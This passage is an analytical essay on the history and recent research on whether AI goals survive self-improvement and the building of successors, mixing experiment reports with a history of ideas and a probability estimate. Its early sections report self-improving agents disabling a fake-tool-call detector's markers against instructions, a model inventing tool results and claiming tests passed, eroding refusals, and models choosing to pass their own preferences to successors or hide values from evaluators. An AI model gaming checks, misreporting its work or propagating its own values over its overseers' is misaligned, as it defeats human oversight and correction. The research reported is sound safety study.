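After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had, for instance, given themselves finer editing tools and started making several attempts at a task and picking the best. These changes also helped when the agent ran on other models. Running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than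 their own parents, so a program that kept only improvements would not have produced it.

No agent in this scheme has to preserve a goal, because the outer loop sets the standard of success. That loop chooses the parents and runs the tests, and the agents cannot modify it, so each new agent faces the same test as its ancestors. But the test measures programming, and Zhang and colleagues note that if a test omits something people care about, such as safety, the loop could amplify the resulting faults over successive generations.

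A smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how. When its input was very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it reported that six software tests had all passed. The researchers ran the loop on this problem for 150 rounds. An agent could earn up to two points on each task, one for logs with no sign of faked tool use and one for really using tools throughout. To detect fakes, they had the agent's code attach special markers to the record of every genuine tool call. If a marker turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

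One agent scored 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting fake results from the text. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the markers that the detector relied on, although its instructions said not to change them, so the detector found no faked tool calls even though the model was still making them. The loop is more likely to select high scorers as parents, so the agent that had disabled the check was more likely to have offspring than the one that had partly solved the problem.

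This is very close to what H59 did. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions, and found that agents defeated the measure more often when they could see them. But the markers were still in code that the agents could edit, and Lenat had already learned that Eurisko's heuristics could reach any safeguard placed in such code. For future systems, Zhang and colleagues suggest something like Lenat's solution, an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it. They note that it would be hard to give a system an incentive to keep any principles its designers build in.

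By contrast, systems called Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive whole branches of the family tree are. An outer loop that can change is harder to rely on. Suppose a selection procedure at first accepts only agents that pass a safety test, then drops the test to save time. The agents it has already accepted are as safe as before, but nobody has tested the next ones. Pu and colleagues conclude more generally that when a revised mechanism selects successors, people must recheck any guarantee that held for the old one. They regard it as an open question whether goals and constraints will last through long sequences of such revisions.

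Researchers can also give the agents values explicitly. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) separates the effect of stated values from the effects of the task and the scoring, which earlier experiments had not done. It found that values affected performance on a range of tasks, but agents given values from the AI literature did no detectably better than agents given none. People still have to oversee the design of the values, so they still face the question of which goals the agents should start with.

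### Traits that nobody tests for

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let agents improve themselves at ordinary work, then checked whether the agents still refused harmful requests. Developers train most language models to refuse such requests, but refusal played no part in the scoring.

In one experiment, a coding agent worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies for later use. The underlying model did not change, but the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% without these notes to 54.4% with them. In another, a program spent 20 rounds looking for a better sequence of steps for solving coding problems. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, though the new sequence looked harmless. It made three attempts at each task and picked the best, tending to favor more detailed answers, which can be more harmful when the request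 is for malicious software.

Agents that trained their own models got worse too. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding tasks and learns by solving them. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe, although the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Two models that they followed for 200 training steps declined gradually. A simulated customer-service agent that learned from ratings behaved well for 50 rounds, then suddenly got worse after it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60 it had concluded that refunds lead to high ratings, and its behaviour collapsed.

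In these experiments, success at ordinary work decides which changes survive, so nothing protects the habit of refusing, just as nothing protected D in von Neumann's automaton. The remedies that Shao and colleagues tried restored only part of the habit. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training after Absolute Zero raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score. The results show that an agent can get better at its work while losing a habit its makers wanted it to keep. They do not show that any agent began to pursue a new goal, because refusing is a trained habit and not necessarily a goal.

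Gradual losses are easy to miss if each version is compared only with the one before, so *SAHOO* measures drift from the first model. In the earlier example, each upgrade to a chess program raises the value of a draw by 0.01. After 50 upgrades the value has risen by 0.5, but comparing consecutive versions would never show a change larger than 0.01.

Models also differ in how carefully they check their own successors. In Stroganov's experiments, each version of a model drafted its next system prompt, could test the draft thoroughly in conversation, and then decided whether to adopt it. Claude Opus 4.5 held about 14 test conversations per version, rejected 72% of its drafts and always decided to stop within ten versions. GPT-4o held about three and rejected 4%. In one run, GPT-4o announced a "remarkable evolution" when it adopted its fiftieth version, although it had mostly replaced adjectives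 and headings.

### When one model trains or designs another

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The student can pick up bad behaviour even if the training data look harmless, an effect known as subliminal learning. Askin (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, varied the subject and type of task in the data to see what affects this. For a given teacher, the data affected how much bad behaviour the student inherited, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks showed it most strongly.

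The effect was stronger when the student wrote the text itself and learned from the teacher's assessment of it than when it trained on text the teacher had written. So people cannot rule out inheritance by checking the teacher's output for problems. Von Neumann's majority rule would not help either, because it corrects accidental errors, and here the student copies its teacher more completely than anyone intended.

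In these cases the teacher doesn't choose what to pass on, but Hao and Ho tested models that could choose. Their original models, which had no special training, nearly always put a successor under the operator's control when they had that option. Hao and Ho also ran a scenario without it. Each model read that it was building a successor with permanent settings and that no backup of itself would remain. It could give the successor its own preferences or different ones, and could also decide whether to train the successor to identify with those preferences. The original models passed on their own preferences in about 98% of answers. They may be willing to defer to people when the question mentions people, and otherwise treat their own preferences as the default.

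In a third scenario, also hypothetical, the model prepared training data for its successor. The data contained equal shares of six views of what the word "I" refers to, and the model could increase one view's share to half. Models that had learned to identify with their objective chose to increase the share of the matching view in 77% of answers.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes the choosing question as a test item. The model must imagine designing its successor and choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' official goals, or to the model's own values while hiding this from evaluators. A model might reject the second plan because it objects to the deception and still want its values to survive. According to the paper's subtitle, discourse about AI causes "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment", which suggests that models learn how to behave partly from what people write about AI.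 That writing includes decades of argument about whether machines will protect their goals, so a model's answer may also repeat the argument without being independent evidence for it.

### How far AI now builds AI

A model's preferences about its successor matter more when people do less of the work of building it. In *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, May 2026), Jack Clark argued that AI can already automate writing and checking code, a major part of AI research. He cited measurements by the evaluator METR of the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026.

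Coding is only part of research, though. Epoch AI, a research group, has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. The group calls the list a first attempt and suggests tracking what fraction of the tasks AI has automated.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents doing work that is harder to check than code. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors rejected both results. The agents could tell whether their code ran, but were much worse at judging whether their research was good. A machine that has to check a successor's goals needs the kind of judgment the agents lacked when assessing their research.

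Google DeepMind has set two thresholds for its models' ability to do AI research, one for automating it and one for accelerating it. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, notes that the official description of the company's Gemini 4 Argon model lists neither as reached. The site estimates the chance that a crossing will be reported by late 2027 at about 30%.

### What the builders called the problem

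Some of these researchers had read the theory of machine goals, and others describe similar failures in the ordinary language of their trade.

| Work | Name for the problem | Earlier writers cited |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat | A "bug" | None on machine goals |
| Zhang and colleagues | "Objective hacking" | Good, Yudkowsky, Bostrom |
| Shao and colleagues | "Misevolution" | Research on open-ended systems and the safety of language models |
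| Pu and colleagues | Whether a revision preserves authorised goals | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff; Fallenstein and Soares; Everitt and colleagues |
| Hao and Ho | "Self-propagation" | Omohundro; Soares and colleagues |
| Stroganov | Whether values persist or drift | Omohundro, Bostrom |

Lenat is the clearest case of someone who came across part of the problem on his own. He wrote almost twenty years before the Singularity Institute existed, and his fourteen references include neither Good nor von Neumann. He treated the problem purely as a bug, which he explained and fixed before going on to the next domain, and he did not ask whether a more capable program would get around the protected code.

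Zhang and colleagues cite Yudkowsky and Bostrom in their general discussion of safety. But they explain the agent that removed the markers by referring to reward hacking, in which a learning program exploits its reward, and Goodhart's law, the observation from social science that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They could have diagnosed this fault without any theory of successors. Their wider programme comes from research on open-endedness, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* traces to artificial life, the attempt to reproduce in computers the endless novelty of biological evolution. Barricelli was attempting this on the computer at von Neumann's institute in 1953.

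Shao and colleagues believe they are the first to study misevolution systematically. Their survey of related work does not mention the Singularity Institute, but they may not have rediscovered its ideas independently, since they could have picked them up from the safety research they do cite. People concerned with AI safety have also gone back to Lenat's program, Eurisko. In an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg compare some of its heuristics to viruses. They say the credit-taking heuristic puts its name on other useful heuristics, which makes Eurisko use it more often, whereas in Lenat's own account it put its name on conjectures.

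## Why the early writers did not ask

The early writers may not have asked because they never thought that far ahead. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, writes that the pioneers of artificial intelligence expected machines to match people soon but "mostly did not contemplate" machines that would surpass them, as though imagining the first step had used up their imagination. He adds that they mostly did not consider that their work might be risky.

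This probably applies to most of the people who wrote programs in the 1950s and 1960s. Bostrom describes a field busy responding to sceptics. When they said that no machine could ever do some particular thing, researchers built a program that did it on a small scale. The Logic Theorist, for example, proved most of the theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Programs like this gave researchers no reason to ask whether a successor would keep the same goals.

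But the explanation doesn't work for Good or for the others who wrote about machines that outdo people or build better machines. Bostrom quotes Good as perhaps the first to set out the essentials of an intelligence explosion. The table compares these writers on the five questions. "Yes" means that the writer raised the question about machines, even briefly. "In part" means that he raised part of it, or asked it about something other than machines.

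| Writer | Initial goal | Control | Copying | Choosing | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann, 1948–55 | – | – | In part | – | In part |
| Turing, 1951 | In part | Yes | – | – | – |
| Moore, 1956 | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Price, 1957 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Good, 1959–82 | Yes | Yes | – | In part | In part |
| Samuel, 1960 | In part | Yes | – | – | – |
| Wiener, 1960–63 | Yes | Yes | In part | – | – |
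| Vinge, 1979–93 | Yes | Yes | In part | – | In part |
| Minsky, 1984 | Yes | Yes | – | – | In part |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | In part | In part | – | – | In part |
| Moravec, 1988 | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Minsky, 1992 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |

Ten of the twelve rows have a "yes" under control and six under the initial goal, but the other three columns have only one each. These writers were chosen because they wrote about powerful or self-reproducing machines, so they are not a fair sample of the period and the table does not contradict Bostrom's "mostly". An explanation should account for the imbalance between the columns and for three exceptions. Moore warned about copying in 1956. In Price's machines, a year later, learned goals overrode the built-in ones, a kind of drift that none of the columns quite covers. In 1992 Minsky had a robot raise both the choosing and the checking questions.

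### Goals that could not change by definition

The founders of cybernetics defined purpose in a way that left no room for a goal to change. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the definition grew out of Wiener's wartime work with Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because its hands are not heading for any final position. The torpedo works by negative feedback, using signals from the target to detect how far off course it is and steering to reduce the error.

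Suppose a torpedo points 10 degrees to the right of a ship and corrects half of its error every second. The error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, and the torpedo hits. If it corrects by two and a half times the error instead, it swings 15 degrees to the left, then 22.5 to the right, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that patients with a diseased cerebellum do much the same when they lift a glass of water, swinging it wider and wider until the water spills.

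They could therefore explain how a machine fails to reach its goal, but not how it might come to have a different one. If a fault makes the torpedo home in on a second ship, and it closes on that ship with little error, it is working perfectly by their definition, because they measured error only relative to the goal being pursued. They also deliberately left out an object's internal structure, which a machine would have to reproduce to build another. They remarked that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, whether born or made in a laboratory, but they did not discuss whether the laboratory's cat would have the same goals.

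Good's definition of learning similarly holds the aim fixed, and utility theory starts from preferences that somebody already has. People who think this way would likely worry about which goal to give a machine and how to stop it, and would leave the last three columns almost empty. Good and Wiener nearly fit this pattern.

The definitions made it easy to treat goals as fixed, but anyone who had reason to could still ask what would happen if goals changed. The Evaluator in Price's story is a feedback device, yet he described learned goals taking over from built-in ones. The physiology behind the 1943 paper also allowed for changeable goals. Rosenblueth had been the chief collaborator of Walter Cannon, who studied how the body holds quantities such as its temperature steady. According to *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, Cannon had pointed out that demands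 on such a system might alter the value it seeks. In a fever, for example, the body maintains a temperature of 39 degrees instead of the usual 37.

### Evolution as the model

Von Neumann, unlike Good, thought about change in descendants and wanted it, because he was trying to explain evolution. *From Idea to Reality* quotes Freeman Dyson's 1979 summary, according to which evolution does not have to redesign the basic machinery, but only to modify and extend the instructions.

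People had thought about machines in this way since the 1860s. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin describe a talk by the future economist Alfred Marshall to a Cambridge debating club in about 1867. Marshall imagined a machine whose brain was a set of wheels connected by bands. When two wheels moved at the same time, the band between them tightened, so the machine learned to associate things and could develop instincts. If the machine made copies of itself with slight accidental differences, the copies best at supplying themselves with fuel would tend to stay active longest, and instincts would accumulate over the generations.

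This is selection acting on what machines are disposed to do, almost ninety years before Moore. Suppose that Marshall's first machine had an instinct to grind corn. Its descendants would probably lose the instinct if grinding got in the way of finding fuel. But Marshall wanted to know how much of the mind's activity physical mechanisms could explain, and nobody in his example needed any corn. (The talk remained unpublished until 1994, so it can't have influenced many people.)

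Using evolution as a model explains how von Neumann could analyse inherited change so thoroughly without counting it as a loss. But Moore started from the same automaton and reached the opposite conclusion. He imagined an owner who expected a harvest of magnesium every year, and to such an owner a mutation in D is damage. Von Neumann's lectures don't mention an owner. The evolutionary model alone therefore doesn't explain why von Neumann did not ask the copying question, which someone could reach quickly by adding a person with a use for the machines.

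This explanation also fits Barricelli, Zuse and Pask, who hoped that machines would evolve, but not Good, whose machines are deliberately designed.

### Docility and the switch

Most writers seem to have thought of the danger as a conflict between people and machines, since the control column is nearly full. That view goes back at least to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" into English. In the play, the robots rise up and surround their factory, and the people inside can bargain only with the document that explains how to make more robots. Taylor and Dorin compare this to a struggle for the robots' DNA.

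Even harmless machines prompted the same worry. In 1958 the geneticist Lionel Penrose showed a congress in Montreal a film of wooden blocks that hooked together into copies of a starting pair when someone shook them along a channel. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the *Montreal Gazette* raised fears of an artificial replicator getting "out of control".

A good argument for thinking about control first is that if people can stop any machine whenever they like, they can repair or scrap one whose goal has changed. Preserving goals is then convenient but not essential. Turing's power switch and Good's docile machine would both have this effect if they worked. But once machines build machines, each successor has to inherit docility too. Similarly, migration keeps Moore's plants in check only if it is copied correctly into each new plant. This may be why Moore advised against letting them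 evolve, though he did not spell out the connection.

Price's inventor has complete control over the machines and drowns every one in the field, but he still can't produce a benevolent one. Minsky's programmer, Brian, turns to lasting ideals only after his off switch and censors have failed. Price and Minsky both settle the question of control first and are then left with the machine's goals. Good and Wiener thought control would be difficult but did not rule it out, so they had more reason to keep thinking about control.

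### Programs that did what people told them

Samuel held that a machine's intentions all come from its programmer. Perhaps people trusted programs to carry out their instructions faithfully, and had no self-improving program from which to learn otherwise. The proposal for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, often regarded as the start of artificial intelligence as a field, did list machines that "improve themselves" among its aims, next to machines that use language (quoted in Bostrom). Samuel's own checkers program improved its play, but only by a standard he had chosen.

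The self-reproducing machines of the 1950s were no more instructive. Penrose's simplest blocks came in two types, A and B, and a starting pair in the order A–B produced only A–B pairs. Homer Jacobson, a chemistry professor in New York, built a two-car "organism" that stood on a siding of a model railway, picked out passing cars and assembled them into a second organism on the next siding. As *From Idea to Reality* explains, the leading car stored the instructions, but every car of that type arrived with them already stored, so the organism never had to copy them and could not introduce copying errors.

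But von Neumann did not assume that a machine always does what its instructions require. In his Illinois lectures, he estimated how reliable each part must be if one failure ruins the whole system. A computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each acting 100,000 times a second, will average about seven hours between errors only if a tube fails no more than about once in 10<sup>13</sup> actions. For a human nervous system to last 60 years, the neurons could fail only once in 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> actions. He said that tubes are not that reliable and that neurons probably aren't either, so organisms must be able to keep working in spite of errors.

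Moore and Price also raised their worries without a self-improving program to learn from. Lenat had one, and when a rule in it took credit for other rules' discoveries, he called this a bug and fixed it. So experience with such a program was neither necessary for seeing part of the problem nor enough to reveal a general one. Faith in programs explains Samuel well, and may also explain why so few programmers took up what Moore had said about machines on a beach.

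### Remarks in lectures about something else

Von Neumann and Good both discussed future machines only briefly, in works on other subjects. In a note to the published version of his 1948 lecture, von Neumann warned that he had edited it only slightly, that it was often sketchier than he would have liked, and that readers should take it as a general outline. Good described his intelligence explosion on the last page of a lecture about perceptrons. On the same page, he suggested that schizophrenics who are good at analysing unconscious thoughts might work on artificial brains as occupational therapy. It would be unreasonable to expect a careful theory of machine motives in either lecture.

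This explains why they wrote so little on the subject, but not why they used the little space they had for other questions. Good said that machines must have the aim of serving human beings, and he could have added in about as many words that later machines must keep it. Moore gave his warning in only half a sentence.

Von Neumann was also careful to say what he was leaving out. At Illinois, he admitted that by starting from ready-made parts he had left out half of the problem, and perhaps the more important half. He meant the question of what such parts consist of, and why nature uses the molecules it does. He also put off the problem of fuel. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the models he planned after the grid of cells would have included continuous motion and probability. He did not say he would return to the machines' purposes. He might have reached them in his promised remarks on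 evolution, but nothing shows that he planned to.

His early death is therefore a weaker explanation than it first appears, and it does not apply to Good, who lived until 2009 and returned to the subject repeatedly. Minsky's work gives the explanation some support. He only touched on changing goals in a short afterword, but when he had two chapters he got as far as describing a robot that was afraid to learn. Still, having more space did not always lead a writer to ask the question. Vinge had a whole novella in which to discuss the Mailman's goal, but he let it survive without comment.

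### Machines as heirs

Some writers expected machines to act independently of people and did not mind. Samuel Butler suggested in an 1863 newspaper letter that people were creating their own successors, which would become everything the best and wisest person could dare to aim for. He later became less optimistic about this prospect.

In John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines design a superintelligent machine to fight off invaders from another solar system. That machine starts a series of still better ones, and the last of them wins, but by then nothing else is alive on Earth. The last two people had consoled themselves with the thought that machines are the children of men and that evolution will go on. Moravec also compared machines to children in 1988.

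Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), which Taylor and Dorin also describe, is harder to classify. A humanlike race on a distant planet gives a thinking machine the task of making better versions of itself. The resulting machine meets all their basic needs, and they lose the ability to look after themselves and come to treat it as a god. It then leaves the planet so that they can learn to live independently. Its departure could mean that it has abandoned its job or that it understands the job better than its makers did.

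Welcoming machines with other goals can explain why a writer proposed no remedy, but it can't explain why he didn't ask the question, because he must already have noticed that their goals may differ. This attitude fits Moravec well. It doesn't fit Moore, Price or Minsky, who each treated the change as a failure or a danger, or Good, who wanted machines to serve people and thought the machines might exterminate them. Von Neumann welcomed changes in D, but in these texts he never describes his automata as humanity's heirs.

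Good and von Neumann therefore need separate explanations. The best explanation for Good is that he treated the aim as fixed by definition, a habit that his attention to control probably reinforced. The best explanation for von Neumann is that he was studying evolution and wanted change. The two men also belonged to different discussions. People who worked on self-reproduction thought about inheritance and errors, while people who worked on intelligent machines thought about goals and obedience. Somebody had to combine these subjects to ask whether a goal is inherited, and Wiener did not combine them even though he wrote about both in one short book.

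### Skinner's objection

Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, gave a reason to distrust this inquiry. In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), he complained that historians take a finished doctrine, look for it in older books, and praise or blame their writers for how close they came to it. One of his examples is the medieval writer Marsilius of Padua, who distinguished a ruler's executive role from the people's legislative role. Scholars have argued about whether he had a doctrine of the separation of powers. But that doctrine grew out of a theory about how the Romans lost their liberty, which nobody proposed until about two centuries after his death. Marsilius was adapting Aristotle and could not have meant to join the later debate. Skinner concluded that we cannot say someone failed to do a thing unless he had, and could have had, the intention to try.

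Goal preservation could easily be a doctrine of this kind. Researchers after 2000 gave it a name, formal models and a list of subproblems, and readers who know that work can easily mistake older texts for incomplete versions of it. The objection applies to crediting early writers with the idea as well as to blaming them for missing it. When Good wrote that people should give "them" the aim of serving human beings, he may not have meant anything about whether later machines would inherit that aim. Moore has a "yes" beside his name in the table because his words raise the copying question, but he may have intended only practical advice about keeping a product uniform.

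Good and von Neumann, unlike Marsilius, already had the ideas they needed to ask whether goals would be preserved. If a machine that aims to serve human beings designs a better machine, will the better machine have that aim too? Every idea in that question comes from the last page of Good's 1959 lecture, and he would have understood it immediately. By the end of 1949, von Neumann had a theory of utility, machines that inherit a description, and a majority rule that could correct errors in that description. He could have asked, without any further discovery, whether a table of utilities would survive the copying.

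This reply works for the questions about copying and choosing, but less well for the one about checking. Von Neumann knew that no automaton can predict every other, but the Löbian obstacle concerns machines that act only on proofs, and no discussion that he or Good had joined covered such machines. Blaming either of them for overlooking it would be the mistake Skinner described.

Skinner's approach remains controversial, and *Quentin Skinner’s Revised Historical Contextualism* criticises the version he published in 2002. But he would still answer that having the parts does not give anyone a reason to put them together. Good was arguing that people should build an ultraintelligent machine soon, and von Neumann was explaining how complexity can grow. Neither project required asking whether goals would last, so it is fairer to write that they did not ask than that they failed to ask. Moore did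 have a reason to ask, because his investors would lose their magnesium if the plants stopped coming to be harvested.

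## Would others have found the question independently?

Moore warned against letting his machines evolve more than forty years before the Singularity Institute existed, so at least one part of the question did not depend on the institute. But few others had seen even that much. Someone who thinks the question did depend on the institute can argue from their silence:

1. By the end of the 1950s, von Neumann and Good each had all the ideas needed to ask whether a machine's goal survives when it builds a better machine.
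2. For about half a century, able people wrote about such machines, and nobody made the question a subject of research.
3. So even an able person who has all the ideas is unlikely to put them together.
4. Most of those who did so after 2000 belonged to one small circle or had learned from it.
5. So without that circle, the question would probably have waited much longer.

Step (3) treats silence as a sign that the question is hard to think of, but people may have been interested in other things. Step (5) assumes that people after 2000 would have been as unlikely to ask it as people before, although far more of them were working on AI.

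### Yudkowsky's "null string"

Yudkowsky has argued along these lines about the dangers of AI in general. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect a catastrophe, he wrote, "I figured this stuff out using the null string as input". (A null string is a programmer's term for empty text.) He said that a real peer could write such a list without prompting, and that apparently nobody had, although he had put off writing it himself for about five years. He allowed that some people might have known it all but been unable to write it up clearly, though he doubted it.

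Evan Hubinger, a researcher who posts as evhub, called this criticism of other people ridiculously unfair. In a reply on GreaterWrong, he pointed out that a list combines so many separate ideas that nobody else will ever have written the same one. He was confident that he, Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant had already written about every core technical idea in this list, and he gave earlier sources for most of its points. He then picked three of those points at random and defended in detail his claim that the earlier sources covered them. Another commenter in the end disputed only one of the three.

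Hubinger showed that other people could state these ideas, but not that they would have done so without the institute. Christiano and Garrabrant had both worked with the institute. A commenter raised much the same objection, recalling that something had prompted Hubinger and his co-authors to write a well-known paper and that they had built on existing work.

Yudkowsky did not start from nothing either. When a commenter objected that the null string did not fit Yudkowsky's account of his own youth, someone who was apparently Yudkowsky changed it to a "nearly empty string" of unusual social inputs. He named Moravec, Drexler, Vinge, Ed Regis and Max More as people who had told him that the subject was important. They gave him a reason to combine ideas that the early writers already had but had little reason to combine.

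Yudkowsky helped to found the institute in 2000. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), he realised in 2001 that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily turn out friendly, and in 2003 that making it friendly would be hard. He was working on the subject full-time and later wrote much of the theory, yet he began without seeing the basic problem. This suggests that the problem isn't obvious, but also that a person who keeps thinking about such machines may see it within a year or so.

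In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano rejected Yudkowsky's test. He argued that the list's choice of important ideas mostly reflects Yudkowsky's intellectual focus, so others should not be faulted for not writing it. He mentioned a report from his own organisation that describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity. About half overlap with Yudkowsky's, and he thought the other half were if anything more important. Without the institute, then, researchers might have found some of the same problems, missed others, and identified some that the institute overlooked.

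### What the history of discovery suggests

Sociologists call a discovery a "multiple" if two or more people make it independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 examples in 1922, many of them famous. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that the ones made only once need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of Merton's examples, the chemist Henry Cavendish, who kept many of his discoveries to himself and whose unpublished discoveries were made again by other people.

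Multiples are also common among inventions. Lemley reports in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost every significant new technology was invented by two or more teams working independently at nearly the same time. If the question of goal preservation is like the telephone or the jet engine in this respect, someone else would have found it soon.

But *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) calls a discovery "virtually inevitable" only when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The knowledge existed by the 1950s, but hardly anyone paid attention to the problem until after 2000. By Merton's theory, we should expect those fifty years of silence, and they tell us little about what would have happened once people began to pay attention.

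Merton also warned that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many people worked on the same problem and failed. Lists of multiples also can't include ideas that nobody had. Brian Potter, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, looked at about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that 72 of them, or 38%, had more than one success or near-success. Suppose 1,000 possible inventions attract successful inventors at random, 0.9 each on average. About 407 will attract nobody, 366 will attract one inventor, and 227 will attract two or more. A historian can study only the 593 that somebody made, and 38% of these are multiples, the same share that Potter found. So his result is compatible with a world in which about 40% of possible inventions were never made. It is equally compatible with a world in which hardly any were missed, if some inventions attract many inventors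 and others only one.

Two people are also more likely to have the same idea if it looks important beforehand. Economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several attempts to measure the rate. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that about 2.5% of projects were beaten to publication. If an abandoned idea has a 2–3% chance each year of being published by someone else, the chance that nobody publishes it in 20 years is between 54% and 67%. If the idea is obviously promising and the annual chance is 10%, the chance that nobody publishes it in 20 years is only 12%.

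Clancy concluded that ideas are most at risk of being missed when their importance is not obvious in advance. Goal preservation was probably one such idea before 2000. Stainless steel had seven independent discoverers in four countries, partly because everyone knew rust was expensive. There was no similar financial reason to study goal preservation in 1965, because no one was losing money from a machine designing a successor with the wrong goal.

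Potter doubted that this risk is large. His list includes discoveries such as electrical induction, whose value people recognised only later, and independent discovery by more than one person was still common across the list. He acknowledged that this is weak evidence unless someone separates those discoveries from the rest, which would be difficult. The inventions on his list also all became famous eventually, so it would not include an important idea that everyone overlooked.

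Merton wrote that people had been noticing multiples for at least a century and a half, among them Macaulay, Engels and Einstein, but that hardly anybody had developed the observation behind his theory. It seemed to him "condemned to repetition without extension". The warnings about machines have a similar history. Moore's advice against evolution, Price's story about learned goals and Minsky's frightened robot each contain part of the question, and for decades nobody built on any of them. Without the institute, others might therefore have kept finding the question without producing a literature on it.

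### A simple calculation

Suppose that everyone who writes about self-improving machines has the same unknown chance of asking whether the machines' goals would be preserved, and that before we look at any texts, every value of that chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely (a uniform prior). If *s* of the first *n* authors asked, the chance that the next one will ask is then (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Take ten early authors, about as many as the earlier table compares, and suppose that none of them asked. The chance that the next author is silent too is 11/12. If so, the chance for the one after that is 12/13, and so on up to 40/41 for the thirtieth. Nearly everything cancels when these are multiplied:

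11/12 × 12/13 × … × 40/41 = 11/41

So the chance that at least one of 30 later authors asks the question is 30/41, or about 73%. The silence of ten authors is weak evidence that the next 30 will all be silent.

If two of the ten did ask, the chance that none of the 30 later authors asks is (9 × 10 × 11)/(39 × 40 × 41), or about 1.5%, and the chance that at least one asks rises to about 98%. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

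| Assumption | Chance that at least one later author asks |
|---|---|
| None of 10 asked | 73% |
| One of 10 asked | 93% |
| Two of 10 asked | 98% |
| None asked, and the 30 later authors think so alike that they count as 5 | 31% |
| The same, and the 10 early authors count as only 3 | 56% |
| None of 10 asked, and you start as if you had already met 98 silent authors | 22% |

The estimates in the fourth and fifth rows no longer assume that authors are independent. Thirty people who read the same books and work on the same problems may all overlook the same thing, so they provide fewer than thirty independent chances of someone asking the question. But the early authors also influenced one another. Good had worked with Turing, Moore started from von Neumann's automaton, and Samuel was answering Wiener. Their failure to ask the question is therefore weaker evidence that it was hard to find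 than ten independent failures would be, which raises the estimate again.

The last row uses a different prior. A uniform prior means that, before seeing any evidence, you expect half of all authors to ask the question. Someone who thinks most questions never occur to most people might expect only 1% to ask, and the 98 imaginary silent authors represent that expectation. Ten real authors are too few to settle which prior is better.

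Later authors also differ from earlier ones in ways the formula doesn't include. An author in 2015 could watch programs learn, and a few years later could watch one rewrite its own instructions. On the other hand, the ten early authors are in the sample because they came unusually close to the subject, and thirty typical AI researchers might be much less likely to ask the question.

A larger difficulty is deciding who asked. Moore wrote half a sentence about copying, and Good discussed a machine's refusal to build its successor without saying that its goal was at risk. Potter had to make similar decisions about inventions. He counted the physicist Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor because it described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, although Lilienfeld probably never built one. He would not have counted someone who merely remarked that such a device would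 be useful. By that standard Minsky certainly counts, and Moore probably does, because von Neumann's design explains how a machine could pass on an undesirable trait. But if asking means starting a line of research, nobody before 2000 counts, and the estimate falls back to 73%.

It may be better to count years than authors. If somebody had been 10% likely to start such research in any given year, the chance of fifty years without it would be only about 0.5%. At 2% a year, the chance would be 36%. The lack of such research therefore shows that the rate was low in the second half of the twentieth century.

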